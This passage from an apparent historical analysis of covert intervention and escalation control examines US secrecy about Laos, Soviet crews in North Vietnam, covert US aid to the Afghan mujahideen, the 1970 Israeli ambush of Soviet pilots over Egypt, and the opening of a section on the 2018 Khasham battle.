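Nixon also claimed that no American stationed in Laos had ever died in ground combat. The White House had to correct this within days, after reporters learned that an army captain had died in a ground attack in February 1969.

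Nixon said disclosure would have caused him no political trouble because two earlier presidents had started the operations. He said he had kept quiet to avoid hindering Souvanna's efforts to bring the communist signatories back to the accords. He spoke up because of what he called grossly inaccurate reports that American ground forces were fighting in Laos. The statement was therefore partly an attempt to contain a leak, and in it he disclosed the American role to draw attention to North Vietnam's much larger one. On the same day, he asked the British and Soviet leaders to help restore the accords.

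### Whether the admission widened the war

If Sullivan had been right in 1965, Moscow would now have turned against Souvanna and Hanoi would have invaded in force. The war did grow. Within two weeks, officials under Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, met to discuss "Hard Options on Laos", and the *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* (1970) begin with Kissinger asking for B-52 targets. Nixon's next foreign policy report, in the University of Groningen's *Laos and Cambodia*, put North Vietnamese strength at about 90,000, up from 67,000. In February 1971 South Vietnamese troops invaded southern Laos with American support in Operation Lam Son 719. In the winter of 1971–72, more than twenty North Vietnamese battalions attacked Vang Pao.

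Nixon's admission probably caused little of this. Hanoi had sent 13,000 extra troops and retaken the Plain of Jars before he spoke. In his report, reproduced by the University of Groningen, Nixon linked Hanoi's greater interest in southern Laos to the allied operations in Cambodia, which came after the admission. He also said that he had kept to the policy he announced on 6 March. Souvanna stayed in office. Souphanouvong, who had stopped writing to him in April 1968, started again in April 1970, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in February 1973. Most importantly for Carson's theory, neither China nor the Soviet Union openly fought the United States.

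The disclosure also didn't make Americans demand a larger war. Congress was trying to restrict the fighting. By March 1971 it had prohibited American ground troops from operating outside South Vietnam (So, *Stop Talking about Sorrow*), so Lam Son 719 relied on South Vietnamese ground troops. Whatever secrecy had done earlier, in 1969 and 1970 it was protecting the bombing from doves.

In his reply to the H-Diplo reviewers, Carson suggested that leaders have most to fear from hawks early in a war, before its limits have settled. By 1970 each side had lived with the other's presence in Laos for years, so an admission revealed little that could alarm a government. This is plausible, but it means the 1970 disclosure came too late to show what would have happened in 1964. It also suggests that the case for secrecy weakens as a war goes on, even if officials keep the secret out of habit or convenience.

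Because of the silence, voters and most legislators could not judge a campaign that Wolfson-Ford describes as the largest in history relative to population. The US government often described pilots killed or captured in Laos as lost "in Southeast Asia". By October 1973 the Laotian government was caring for 378,800 displaced people. A 1988 letter from the CIA to the Senate, *Letter to Claiborne Pell from John L. Helgerson* (Helgerson, 1988), shows that officials were still reviewing the October 1969 transcripts for release. When the State Department's Office of the Historian published its documents on Laos, two key papers on the CIA's war remained classified.

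### Soviet and Chinese crews in North Vietnam

The closer parallel with Korea was in North Vietnam, which the United States began bombing openly in 1965. Two nuclear powers, the Soviet Union and China, secretly helped to man the defences against the bombers. Soviet personnel trained North Vietnamese crews to use surface-to-air missiles and sometimes operated the batteries themselves. China sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops, about 320,000 over the course of the war according to Chinese histories.

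Carson finds in *Secret Wars* that American leaders detected such interventions and kept quiet about them. As with the Soviet pilots over Korea, officially confirming that Soviet crews were shooting down Americans could have led to demands to attack the Soviet Union or its ships. But officials also had intelligence sources to protect, and their silence alone doesn't show which concern mattered more.

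They treated only some Chinese deployments as secret. In the Senate debate of December 1969, Mansfield openly discussed the Chinese troops who were building and defending a road in northern Laos. He thought there were four or five battalions, mostly labourers and anti-aircraft gunners, and dismissed reports of two divisions. These troops may have been safer to discuss because they were not defending North Vietnam against American bombers.

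Reiter finds the Soviet role one of the most fascinating episodes in Carson's book and one of the least certain. In the H-Diplo roundtable, he pointed out that no official Soviet account exists and that historians lack reliable figures for how many Soviet troops served or died. They also do not know how much of the troops' work was training and how much was combat, or how much combat flying Soviet pilots did. Reiter offers a simpler reason why the Soviet role stayed small enough to hide, which is that North Vietnam was holding its own in a largely guerrilla war, so Moscow could help without sending an army.

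## Secrets that everyone knows: American aid to the Afghan mujahideen

For most of the 1980s the United States armed the mujahideen, the Islamic guerrillas fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan, without officially admitting it. American newspapers reported the programme and the Soviet government denounced it. In his reply to the H-Diplo reviewers, Carson called it a case of open secrecy and argued that secrecy can still help control escalation after press coverage, though less effectively. The Afghan war is a good test of that claim because the press reported the aid early and Washington kept up the pretence for years.

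Afghan communists seized power in April 1978, and their reforms set off a rebellion. Soviet troops invaded in the last days of 1979, replaced one communist ruler with another, and stayed until February 1989. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) gives the usual estimate of the dead as at least a million civilians, 90,000 guerrillas, 18,000 Afghan government troops and 14,500 Soviet soldiers.

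American help began before the invasion. Charles Cogan, who ran the CIA's Afghan operation in its early years, recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that in the summer of 1979 President Carter approved communications equipment and propaganda support for the rebels, but no weapons. The historian Conor Tobin told VOA (2025) that this modest programme mattered mainly because it built links to the rebels through Pakistani intelligence and reassured Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Carter approved arms within days of the invasion, and the first shipment reached Pakistan on 10 January 1980.

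### How the aid ran

*Afghanistan* (Galster 2001), an introduction to a collection of declassified American papers, describes how the CIA bought Soviet-designed weapons from Egypt, China and elsewhere and shipped them to Pakistan. Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, distributed them to the guerrilla parties based in Peshawar. The Soviet designs let Washington deny its part. They also matched the weapons that the guerrillas captured, so the CIA would have had a practical reason to buy them even if the aid had not been secret.

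Saudi Arabia agreed in 1980 to pay half the cost, according to Ostermann's *New Evidence on the War in Afghanistan*. British, Egyptian and Chinese intelligence also took part. At its height in 1986–87, the coalition was sending about 60,000 tons of weapons, ammunition and communications equipment a year.

The usual estimates put American spending at $20–30 million in 1980 and about $250 million in 1985. By 1987 it had reached nearly $700 million a year, by Galster's account, and Congress eventually provided almost $3 billion, more than all the CIA's other covert operations of the decade combined. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, said at Brookings (2014) that $3–4 billion was a conservative estimate of the cost of arming the guerrillas.

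The Pakistanis decided who got the weapons. Cogan remembered a rule of thumb that gave about 18% each to Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, a radical Islamist, and Ahmad Shah Massoud, the best-known commander in the north. Galster found that Hekmatyar received a disproportionate share and often turned his weapons on rival groups. Cogan conceded that the ISI may have done some things without the CIA's knowledge. The arrangement gave Pakistan great influence over the war and also meant that Pakistan would suffer first if Moscow retaliated.

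### Keeping the pot from boiling over

Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, used to tell William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, that they must keep the pot boiling but not let it boil over. Cogan reports the remark in another of his interviews with the National Security Archive and thinks that most people in Washington agreed with Zia for the first few years. He also cites this concern to explain why Zia turned down an early American offer of $400 million in aid.

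Zia had much to fear. According to a declassified CIA assessment described by Dawn, Pakistani officials suspected the Soviet Union and India of planning to break their country into ethnic vassal states. Pakistan was also an obvious target because, according to the same assessment, it served as a supply base and sanctuary for the insurgents. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, warned Congress that too large an operation might provoke Soviet retaliation against Pakistan, and that some of the weapons would go astray.

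These warnings concern the amount of aid at least as much as its secrecy. A Soviet general losing helicopters would want to hit the camps in Pakistan whether or not US officials had admitted supplying the missiles. Fear of retaliation therefore explains well why the programme started small, but it explains the official silence only if admitting the aid would have provoked the Soviets further.

There is evidence of other motives for secrecy. In 1981 the American embassy in Pakistan advised against funding Afghan refugees too visibly, because attention to American influence "would damage the credibility of the mujahidin". Guerrillas who looked like American agents would have been less useful to Washington, especially in Muslim countries. Shulsky's review of Carson suggests that a government may also hide its part in a war to limit the damage to its reputation if it loses. That concern would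 have made sense in the early 1980s, when the State Department thought the rebels could tie down some 85,000 Soviet troops but could not force them out.

### How the secret became open

MERIP's *The CIA in Afghanistan* (1986) cites a Chicago Tribune story from July 1981 and reports in the New York Times, Time and the Washington Post over the next five years. Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, which was a partner in the programme, had also announced on television that somebody was buying Soviet-type arms from Egypt for the Afghans. James and Colwin's podcast episode in *The Trap* plays a recording of Charlie Wilson, the Texas congressman who became the programme's main champion. Asked whether the United States had sent aid, Wilson called it "a military secret", then cited Sadat and added that it did not take much imagination to work out who the buyer was.

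Officials were more careful not to confirm the aid, even though Congress had publicly called for "effective" material aid to the rebels in a 1984 resolution. When a member of the public wrote to Reagan about Afghanistan in September 1985, the State Department (1985) drafted a reply that mentioned pressure on Moscow to negotiate and "support to victims of Soviet tyranny," which could have meant either humanitarian or military aid.

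*What is the point of keeping a secret if everyone knows*, an article about a talk by Carson in the student newspaper the Chicago Maroon, describes open secrecy as a way to awaken public support and then keep it under control.

American hawks in Congress knew about the programme and kept enlarging it, voting more money than the White House requested. Cogan said in a National Security Archive interview that almost no one in the administration opposed arming the guerrillas, and that the real opposition came from people, including some in Congress, who wanted to do more. The leaks encouraged pressure for better weapons, but not for sending American troops. Weeks observed in the H-Diplo roundtable that Afghanistan is the only significant case in Carson's book of a democracy intervening covertly without also fighting openly, and that it came when a war-weary public was unlikely to push its leaders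 into a conflict. There was therefore little risk of the American public demanding war, which is the danger Carson's theory expects secrecy to contain.

### What Moscow said, and what it held back

Soviet leaders knew about the aid and did not hide it. A document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive records a decision by the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, instructing the KGB and the party's propaganda department to prepare material on interference in Afghanistan by the United States, Pakistan, Iran and China and send it to other countries. This was exposure in Carson's sense, whereas American officials had concealed the involvement of Soviet pilots in Korea.

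The Soviet Union was much more restrained in what it did to Pakistan. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *CPSU CC Politburo Decision on Afghanistan* (1980) contains a memo of 7 April 1980 from the foreign minister, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and a senior party official. They wrote that the insurrections were "encouraged and actively supported from abroad". They proposed sealing the Afghan border, keeping up a coordinated propaganda campaign, and using Cuba's contacts to improve relations between Afghanistan and Pakistan. They thought Pakistan was growing less willing to follow Washington blindly. They did not propose attacking or threatening Pakistan.

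The memo also quotes a 1959 American promise to take "necessary measures including the use of armed forces" if Pakistan were attacked and asked for help. The ministers cited this to argue that Afghanistan could sign a defence treaty and still be nonaligned, so it is not direct evidence of why they left Pakistan alone. But they clearly knew that invading Pakistan could mean war with the United States. In January 1980 Carter had also threatened to use force against any attempt to control the Persian Gulf. Both warnings were public and could have deterred Moscow just as well if Washington had admitted arming the guerrillas.

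Soviet and Afghan government aircraft bombed villages and refugee camps in Pakistan, according to the encyclopedia article *Spillover of the Soviet–Afghan War in Pakistan*. The Afghan secret police, KHAD, carried out many operations there. In 1987 alone, 127 incidents killed 234 people. Pakistani fighters shot down several Afghan and Soviet aircraft near the border, including one flown in August 1988 by Alexander Rutskoi, later Russia's vice-president. In April 1988 an ammunition depot outside Islamabad blew up, killing about 100 people and injuring more than 1,000. Suspicion fell on KHAD and the KGB, but nobody has proved that it was sabotage. Coll's *Spies, Lies and the Distortion of History* argues that so much about the war remains hidden that Afghans have little reason to trust accounts of their own recent past.

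The campaign against Pakistan looks like the covert retaliation that Carson mentions as another way to punish an intervention. It punished Pakistan for helping the guerrillas but stopped well short of an invasion, which the United States could hardly have ignored.

The Afghan leader, Najibullah, wanted to go further. On 20 July 1987 he suggested to Mikhail Gorbachev that Afghanistan provoke serious disturbances in Pakistan's border regions if India launched a limited "preventive attack" on Pakistan as a show of force. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his memoirs that Gorbachev ridiculed such ideas, but Ostermann notes that Gorbachev's answer in the transcript is far more equivocal. The attack never happened. A year before Najibullah's suggestion, Gorbachev had told the Politburo that 40% of the Afghan border was open and could not be closed, and in September 1986 he had proposed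 secret talks with the Pakistanis about bringing exiles into the Kabul government.

Moscow also deliberately made some of its threats visible. In a later paper on restraining Pakistan and the Afghan opposition, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Soviet officials recommended moving aircraft between airfields near the Afghan border "without any camouflage" so that others would see them. They wrote that bombing raids from Soviet territory needed "additional study".

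### From deniable weapons to Stingers

On 27 March 1985 Reagan signed a directive that became the basis for a much larger programme. Preble summarises it as authorising more sophisticated weapons and changing the aim from harassing the Soviet army to forcing it out. The directive itself, the White House's *U.S. Policy, Programs and Strategy in Afghanistan* (1985), is less dramatic. It makes Soviet withdrawal the "ultimate goal", sets interim objectives for 1985–90 such as convincing Moscow that its strategy was failing, and orders officials to make the resistance more effective. It does not mention Stingers or any other specific weapon.

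The directive also gives a reason why Washington did not mind Moscow knowing about the aid. Reagan's staff wrote that the support showed the Soviets American firmness, and that withdrawing it would send the wrong signal to them and to anti-Soviet insurgents elsewhere. The directive still calls the aid a "covert program", which fits Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument that a state can use covert aid to show an enemy its resolve. The secrecy was therefore not meant to hide the aid from the Soviet government.

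Changes in the fighting and new intelligence had weakened the case for caution. As Cogan told the National Security Archive, the guerrillas were inflicting considerable losses on the Soviet army, and in 1984–85 the Soviets began using helicopters in ways that badly hurt the guerrillas. *Anatomy of a Victory*, Steve Coll's 1992 reporting reprinted by Global Issues, adds that the United States had obtained specific intelligence about new Soviet war plans.

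The CIA had preferred weapons that it could explain as captured on the battlefield, but it gave up this excuse in stages.

| Year | Weapon | Made or designed in | What Washington could still deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Rifles and SA-7 anti-aircraft missiles | Soviet designs, supplied by China and Egypt | That any outside power had sent them |
| 1984 | Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns | Switzerland | That the United States had sent them |
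| 1985 | Blowpipe anti-aircraft missiles | Britain | That the United States had sent them |
| 1986 | Stinger anti-aircraft missiles | United States | Very little |

Wilson pushed for the Oerlikon and thought the CIA should disregard plausible denial. Cogan thought the guns were not decisive. But once the guns arrived, nobody could claim that the guerrillas had captured all their weapons from the Soviets, so the Stinger completed a loss of plausible denial that had begun two years earlier.

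The CIA resisted sending American-made arms because it would no longer be able to deny involvement and Pakistan might face retaliation. Several congressmen and officials at the State and Defense departments argued that the guerrillas needed a weapon that worked against helicopters, and their view prevailed. Galster writes that the CIA had never before given American-made weapons to an insurgency in a covert operation. Senator Dennis DeConcini also objected, because he feared that anti-American guerrillas would use the missiles on American aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*. When American forces prepared to enter Afghanistan in 2001, US intelligence estimated that the Taliban still had about 100 of the missiles.

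American support still had limits after 1985. Mohammed Yousaf, a Pakistani officer who managed guerrilla raids and the smuggling of Korans into Soviet Central Asia, complained to Coll that the Americans "chickened out" of taking the war onto Soviet soil. American officials evidently worried more about attacks inside the Soviet Union than about losing deniability.

### What happened after the Stingers

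The guerrillas first fired Stingers in September 1986, near Jalalabad. According to a Pentagon report, the missiles forced more changes in Soviet air tactics over the following months than the previous seven years of war had. Within a year, newspapers were routinely analyzing the missile's role, as in the Christian Science Monitor's *Providing US missiles to Angolan, Afghan insurgents adds new twist* (1987). In the Los Angeles Times (1988), Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official, said on the record that the guerrillas would keep their Stingers in the near term. Another official, who was not named, said that "we" did not issue a second missile without evidence that the first had been used.

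The Soviet Union did not invade Pakistan or attack American forces, but this does not disprove the CIA's fears, because by then Gorbachev wanted to leave Afghanistan. Chernyaev says that Gorbachev had decided to withdraw within months of taking power in March 1985, and names the loss of Soviet public support as the main reason. On 13 November 1986, seven weeks after the first Stinger attack, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the war must end in one year, or two at most. Brezhnev, who sent the troops in, might have reacted differently to the same missiles.

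Pakistan did suffer more. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 270* (1987) described a campaign of air raids, sabotage and terror, along with more military activity on and across the border. According to the directive, this was worsening relations between the refugees and their hosts, and Zia was under pressure at home to be less confrontational. The timing suggests that Moscow was retaliating for the better weapons, though it may simply have wanted a stronger bargaining position before it withdrew.

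The White House responded with more help for Pakistan. Its directive also ordered a review of the government's overseas broadcasting and information work to draw more attention to the war, including the bombing of Pakistan. Each superpower was now trying to expose the other's actions across the Afghan-Pakistani border.

On 14 April 1988 Pakistan and Afghanistan signed accords in Geneva promising not to interfere in each other's territory, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed as guarantors. Under pressure from Congress, Washington added an unwritten condition, which it called "positive symmetry", that it could arm the guerrillas for as long as Moscow armed Kabul. Moscow objected but signed. In the words of the National Security Archive, the two sides had "agreed to disagree". Both knew when they signed that Pakistan would break its promise, because the weapons still had to cross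 its territory.

Soviet leaders were more careful about their own obligations. In January 1989 the Politburo considered leaving a division of about 12,000 men to guard the highway to Kabul. A document in the Bukovsky Archive's *Leave Afghanistan* (2016) calls this "hardly desirable" because the United Nations might ask why the withdrawal was incomplete, even though Pakistan was breaking the accords. The Soviet Union could not have denied keeping a division on the main road as easily as Pakistan could deny sending weapons through the mountains.

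### Collusion, restraint or an open secret

The Soviet Union publicised the American role from early in the war, and by 1987 the United States was publicising Soviet attacks on Pakistan, so the two were not tacitly colluding. In the E-International Relations interview, Carson advised rivals to avoid competing for "public relations wins by exposing one another". The two governments competed in this way over Afghanistan, but the war still did not become a direct clash between them.

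One-sided restraint describes the early years better than tacit collusion does. Washington kept the aid small and deniable while it feared for Pakistan, then relaxed both limits as the fear faded. Moscow also showed restraint in where it sent its army, though not in what it said. For most of the decade the programme was therefore an open secret, which each side used differently. The Americans could arm the guerrillas and impress Moscow without making the guerrillas or Pakistan look like American clients. The Soviet government could blame the rebellion on foreigners without committing itself to act, because no free press or opposition could demand to know why it had not struck back.

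It is harder to establish whether the official silence prevented anything. Moscow had already told its own people who was arming the guerrillas, so an American admission could hardly have surprised Soviet hawks. It might have embarrassed Zia, who had the Soviet army on his border, and made it harder for Moscow to keep dealing with Pakistan. Avoiding those problems was a benefit, but a smaller one than preventing a superpower war. The open American warnings about Pakistan and the Gulf explain the absence of such a war at least as well as the silence does.

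Schuessler reports in the H-Diplo roundtable that Carson's theory correctly predicts both the outcome and the process in 12 of the book's 16 interventions. Those interventions test several claims, including why states hide their own role, why they keep denying it after exposure, and why rivals help them. American conduct in Afghanistan supports the first claim fairly well, since officials did fear escalation, but it supports the second only weakly and the third not at all. The fact that this war stayed limited and unacknowledged is not evidence of tacit collusion, because the Soviet Union did not stay silent about the American role.

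## Silence after a single battle: Israel and Soviet pilots over Egypt in 1970

On 30 July 1970 the Israeli air force lured Soviet fighter pilots into an ambush over Egypt and shot down five of their aircraft. For almost three months neither government officially admitted that their pilots had fought. Unlike the United States in Korea, Israel was a small state that relied on a superpower for its best aircraft, and it had deliberately attacked the forces of the other superpower.

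The battle came late in the War of Attrition, which Egypt began in March 1969 to wear down the Israeli troops who had held the Sinai peninsula since 1967. In January 1970 Israeli jets started bombing targets deep inside Egypt, some of them near Cairo. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, flew to Moscow that month and asked the Soviet Union to defend Egyptian airspace. The Soviets sent an air-defence division of about 10,000 men, with missile batteries and two regiments of fighters. According to Ynetnews' *When Israel fought the Soviets*, the troops began landing in March, painted their vehicles in Egyptian colours and wore Egyptian-style uniforms. Egypt and the Soviet Union denied that the troops were there.

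Historians disagree about whether the Israeli raids caused the deployment. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue on History News Network that the Soviet Union intervened as part of Egypt's preparations for an eventual offensive across the Suez Canal. An American Historical Association article cites a Soviet sergeant, Gennady Shishlakov, who recalled landing at Alexandria with the vanguard in October 1969, three months before the deep raids. Much of the Russian evidence consists of such recollections, because Moscow has not released its policy documents. If Shishlakov's date is right, Soviet leaders had accepted some risk of fighting Israel before the raids gave them a defensive reason to do so.

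### What Israel revealed in April

Israel had been willing to expose the Soviet pilots before the battle. On 29 April its state radio announced that Soviet pilots were flying operational missions from bases in Egypt. Soviet officials said the same day that they had "no information", according to *Israel Government Announces Officially Russian Pilots Are Flying Egyptian Jets*, a dispatch from the Jewish news agency JTA. Prime Minister Golda Meir had reportedly asked President Nixon to reconsider his decision to hold back more American jets. An unnamed American official complained that the Israelis were "trying to make it our problem".

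JTA's *Gen. Bar-Lev Discloses Russia Has Taken over Entire Egyptian Air Defense System* reports that Haim Bar-Lev, Israel's chief of staff, thought news of the Soviet role would persuade Nixon to sell the aircraft at once. Egyptian official sources called the Israeli claim propaganda.

The Soviet pilots seemed to speak Russian over the radio deliberately, so that the Israelis would know who was coming, whereas their predecessors in Korea had tried to disguise their radio talk. This is close to what Carson means by the backstage, since the pilots identified themselves to the enemy while their government told the public nothing.

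The warning worked for a while. HistoryNet reports that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, halted the deep raids in April because he worried about killing Russians. The newspaper Israel Hayom describes a tacit understanding that Israeli planes would stay within 30 km of the canal. Time reported that Israel also set an explicit limit for the Soviet side, warning Moscow through several diplomatic channels that any Russian who came within 25 miles (40 km) of the canal risked a dogfight. If both reports are right, the limits left a strip about 10 km wide between the two air forces.

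Soviet crews then moved their missiles towards the canal. On 30 June they shot down two Israeli Phantoms, American-made jets that Israel wanted more of. They shot down two more in July. On 25 July Soviet fighters chased Israeli Skyhawk attack planes into Sinai and hit one, which landed safely. Israel's commanders took a plan for an ambush to the cabinet that day, and Meir approved it.

### Three minutes on 30 July

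The plan relied on making Israeli aircraft look less dangerous than they were. Four Phantoms attacked a radar station near the Gulf of Suez while imitating the flight pattern of Skyhawks. Four Mirage fighters crossed into Egypt further south, flying so close together that they looked on radar like a single reconnaissance plane. Other Mirages waited over Sinai, too low for radar to detect. Soviet controllers sent up 24 MiG-21s, by Ynetnews's count, and the Israelis closed in.

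The fight lasted less than three minutes. The Israelis shot down five MiGs, and a Soviet missile damaged one Mirage, which got back to base. Four Soviet pilots died. Ynetnews counts three killed and two who ejected, but one of those two, Yevgeny Yakovlev, also died. Israel at first claimed only four aircraft because the fifth, flown by Vladimir Zhuravlev, flew some distance before crashing.

Israel knew whom it was fighting because a new military unit listened to Russian radio traffic. According to Israel Hayom, the unit discovered the Soviet presence when it heard two supposedly Egyptian pilots speaking Russian on a routine patrol. The cabinet therefore knew, when it approved the ambush, that Soviet airmen would probably be killed. Israel could not call the attack a mistake, as Washington had done after the 1950 strafing of a Soviet airfield.

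### What each government said

| Government | In the days after the battle | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Announced that it had shot down four Egyptian MiG-21s | Meir said in October 1970 that the pilots were Soviet |
| Soviet Union | Said nothing | Issued veterans with a medal inscribed "Moscow-Cairo"; a Russian plan for a memorial followed in 2014 |
| Egypt | Denied losing any aircraft | The Egyptian press reported five Soviet losses in August 1972 |
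| United States | Made no official comment | Declassified papers show private talks with Moscow and Israel about the Soviet forces |

Israel had begun to hide the fighting before the ambush. JTA's *Four Egyptian Soviet-built MIG21s Downed by Israeli Jets Crash on Egyptian Territory*, published on the day of the battle, notes that Israeli spokesmen again denied knowing of any clash with Soviet planes on 25 July. A London newspaper had already reported that clash.

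Foreign journalists identified the dead pilots as Soviet within days. In early August, *Time* reported that Soviet pilots had been flying the MiGs and that all sides had "prudently refused to admit" it. JTA's *Presence of Soviet Air Commander in Egypt Evidence Downed MIGs Were Russian-piloted* quotes the magazine and reports that an Israeli spokesman, asked about the pilots' nationality, said that only intercepted radio conversations could identify a pilot and would not say whether Israel had any.

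The Israeli newspaper Maariv also linked a visit to Cairo by the Soviet air force commander, Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, to the loss of "Russian-piloted" planes. On 12 August an American newspaper carried a wire story that attributed the claim to Israel, although the government had still not announced it.

Meir confirmed it on 25 October at a youth rally in New York, where she cited the battle as proof that Russian pilots were in Egypt. Maariv published a full account the next day. JTA's *Israel's Downing of Soviet Planes Indicates Soviet Pilots No Match for Israelis* explains that Israeli papers had not printed the details earlier because the government had not announced them.

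The ambush itself stayed obscure for longer. In 1976 an Israeli air force magazine published the first account by a pilot who had taken part. According to the summary in JTA's *Israeli Fighter Pilots Have Low Opinion of Soviet Counterparts*, the Soviet jets had chased Israeli reconnaissance planes on their way home. The Israelis had meant their bait to look like such planes.

Egypt stopped hiding the wider Soviet presence before its press reported the air battle. In August 1971 the New York Times published Beecher's *Egypt Said to Get More Russian-Piloted Squadrons*, which put the number of Soviet military personnel in the country at 15,000 to 20,000. That December Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, told the newspaper that Red Army officers and soldiers were manning missile sites away from the canal. In 1972, the year Sadat expelled most of the Soviet troops, the Egyptian press reported the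 loss of the five Soviet-flown aircraft. Egyptian officers had been quietly delighted by the battle's result, because the Soviets had long blamed Egypt's own losses on poor flying.

### What the superpowers said in private

On 27 July, three days before the battle, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent Nixon a message about the Soviet "military presence" in Egypt. He offered to consider the question after a political settlement, provided that other states accepted obligations too. Kissinger forwarded the message on 4 August in a memo later published as *Soviet Note on the Middle East* (Kissinger, 1970), where he wrote that this condition was of "cosmetic importance" to Moscow. The Soviet leaders evidently cared how a withdrawal would look, even in a private exchange where they barely disguised that they had troops in Egypt.

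Also on 4 August, the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov called on Kissinger to discuss Cuba. Kissinger found him "extremely cordial", and his record of the conversation does not mention the four dead pilots. The next day Kissinger and Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, discussed Soviet involvement in the Egyptian military, according to the catalogue entry for the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Rabin and Mr. Kissinger, Wednesday, Aug. 5, 1970* (1970).

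Moscow clearly did not want the battle to spoil its dealings with Washington. But it could have wanted to protect those dealings even if the public had known about the battle, so the friendly tone is only weak evidence that secrecy was necessary.

### Why Israel talked in April and kept quiet in July

The popular explanation for the silence is fear of escalation. St. Louis Jewish Light's *How a secret war between the USSR and Israel* (2021) suggests that both sides kept the news from the public because it might have provoked a strong American response and even a world war. Kissinger had indeed warned Nixon in June 1970 of a "major-power war" over the region, according to the archive's summary of *Mid-East issues* (Kissinger, 1970). But neither document records an Israeli or Soviet official giving fear of escalation as the reason for the silence.

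Israel's changing behaviour fits the escalation argument fairly well. In April it announced that Soviet pilots were in Egypt. Announcing in July that it had killed some of them would have been much more provocative, so Δp in the worked example was higher.

The gain from exposure, g, had probably fallen too. In April Israel could present itself as the victim of Soviet intervention and ask for jets. An honest account in July would have shown that Israel had laid a trap for Soviet pilots while Nixon was asking it to accept a ceasefire. By October Israel was complaining about Soviet missiles near the canal, and the battle had become useful evidence of Soviet involvement. A government that chose the most advantageous moment to speak would have behaved much as Israel did.

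The need to protect intelligence sources explains less of the silence here than it did in Korea. The press had reported in April that Israel knew about the pilots from intercepted radio messages, so identifying them as Soviet in July would have revealed little. Still, the spokesman's evasive answer shows that the military preferred not to discuss its methods.

Carson's argument about hawks is hard to apply to Israel, where the public would probably have celebrated the victory. It plausibly applies to Moscow instead, where an official Israeli boast might have made it harder for the leadership to accept the defeat. But the Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to keep quiet, which was that its pilots had lost badly.

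Silence did not prevent retaliation either. According to Maariv, Kutakhov told his pilots to avoid combat unless they had a marked advantage. Soviet forces turned to their missiles instead. On 3 August they set up decoy batteries, hid the real ones and fired on the Israeli aircraft that came to attack. They shot down one Phantom and badly damaged another. The navigator of the first plane, Moshe Goldwasser, died in Egyptian captivity. Secrecy allowed Moscow to take limited revenge without having to explain it, but it is impossible to say whether publicity would have led to anything worse.

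### The ceasefire and the missiles

The ceasefire took effect on 7 August, eight days after the battle. Nasser had accepted the American plan before the battle, and JTA's report of 30 July refers to his acceptance as already known. The Israeli government decided on 31 July to accept the plan. In the decision, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The War of Attrition* (1970), the government presented its acceptance as a reply to Nixon's appeals and did not mention the Soviet pilots.

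The two sides had agreed not to move new weapons into a zone along the canal. Israel said the Egyptians and Soviets were bringing anti-aircraft missiles into the zone within hours, and gave Washington photographs and electronic evidence. American officials took this evidence less seriously than Israel did because they thought starting negotiations was more important.

*NSC Special Review Group Meeting, August 12, 1970, "Middle East"* (Wilson Center, 1970) contains the minutes of a White House meeting five days into the truce. One official counted 35 occupied missile sites within 50 km. Kissinger said Washington had offered Israel a package of weapons to get the ceasefire and should now deliver it. The package included Shrike missiles, which home in on radar, and cluster bombs for attacking the sites. Joseph Sisco of the State Department wanted to tell Rabin that Israel could use the equipment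 only if the ceasefire broke down.

Sisco also said that the Americans had had to "shove some things down [the Israelis'] throats", and Kissinger expected to have to press Israel further to keep the negotiations alive. So Washington played down a breach by its rival's side to preserve an agreement, while its own ally publicised it. This is closer to how the signatories treated violations in Laos than to the silence about the battle, since Israel's accusations were public from the start.

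### Whether silence helped to end the fighting

Silence about the battle is unlikely to have caused the ceasefire, because Egypt had accepted it before the battle and Israel accepted it the day after. At most, silence protected the settlement during the week before it took effect, when it was already within reach.

The secret was already leaking that week, but the settlement survived. An official Israeli announcement might have been more dangerous than a magazine report, since Moscow would have had to answer it and Nasser might have found it awkward to stop fighting just after his Soviet protectors had lost a battle. Nobody in the minutes of 12 August mentions this danger or the battle, but by then the truce had begun and the officials had other things to settle.

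Other reasons why Israel agreed to stop are better documented. Kissinger credited American weapons, though he had an interest in crediting American diplomacy. Ginor and Remez credit the Soviet missiles, which were destroying Israeli planes and crews faster than Israel could sustain. *Airpower in 20th Century* puts the loss at five Phantoms, and Ynetnews says that Israeli planners had found no tactical answer to the missiles. These explanations are compatible, because the losses left Israel needing both a pause and more weapons. Sisco thought Nasser might have agreed because the Arabs "were beginning to hurt".

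Maariv's correspondent suggested that the battle had cleared the way for Israel's acceptance by showing that the Soviets would risk a direct confrontation. The correspondent dated the acceptance to seven days after the battle, but it came the day after. The battle could still have influenced a cabinet that was already close to agreeing, but the same cabinet had chosen to fight it after Soviet pilots had already shown that they would fire.

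Meir's announcement in October is a partial test of what official acknowledgement would have done. It came 79 days into a truce due to last 90, and neither the Soviet Union nor Egypt resumed the war. But by then the battle was no longer news and both sides were used to the truce, so the same announcement might have been riskier on 31 July.

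## Fighters a state can disown: the 2018 battle at Khasham in Syria

In Korea and Egypt, the Soviet Union had to hide the involvement of its own military airmen. A government that sends private fighters has less to hide, because it can admit that a battle took place, and even that some of its citizens died there, while denying that they were its soldiers. Russia did this in February 2018, after American aircraft and artillery killed dozens of Russian mercenaries near the town of Khasham in eastern Syria.

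Carson wrote about the battle within two weeks, in Good Authority's *Russia and the U.S. just defused a potential crisis in Syria*. He listed three ways rivals can defuse a deadly incident: keep it secret, distance themselves from it once it has leaked, or admit it and apologise. Calling dead men contractors or volunteers is a form of distancing. During the Vietnam War, the United States planned to distance itself by blaming "apparent navigational error" if deaths on secret missions into Laos became public.

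### The Wagner Group
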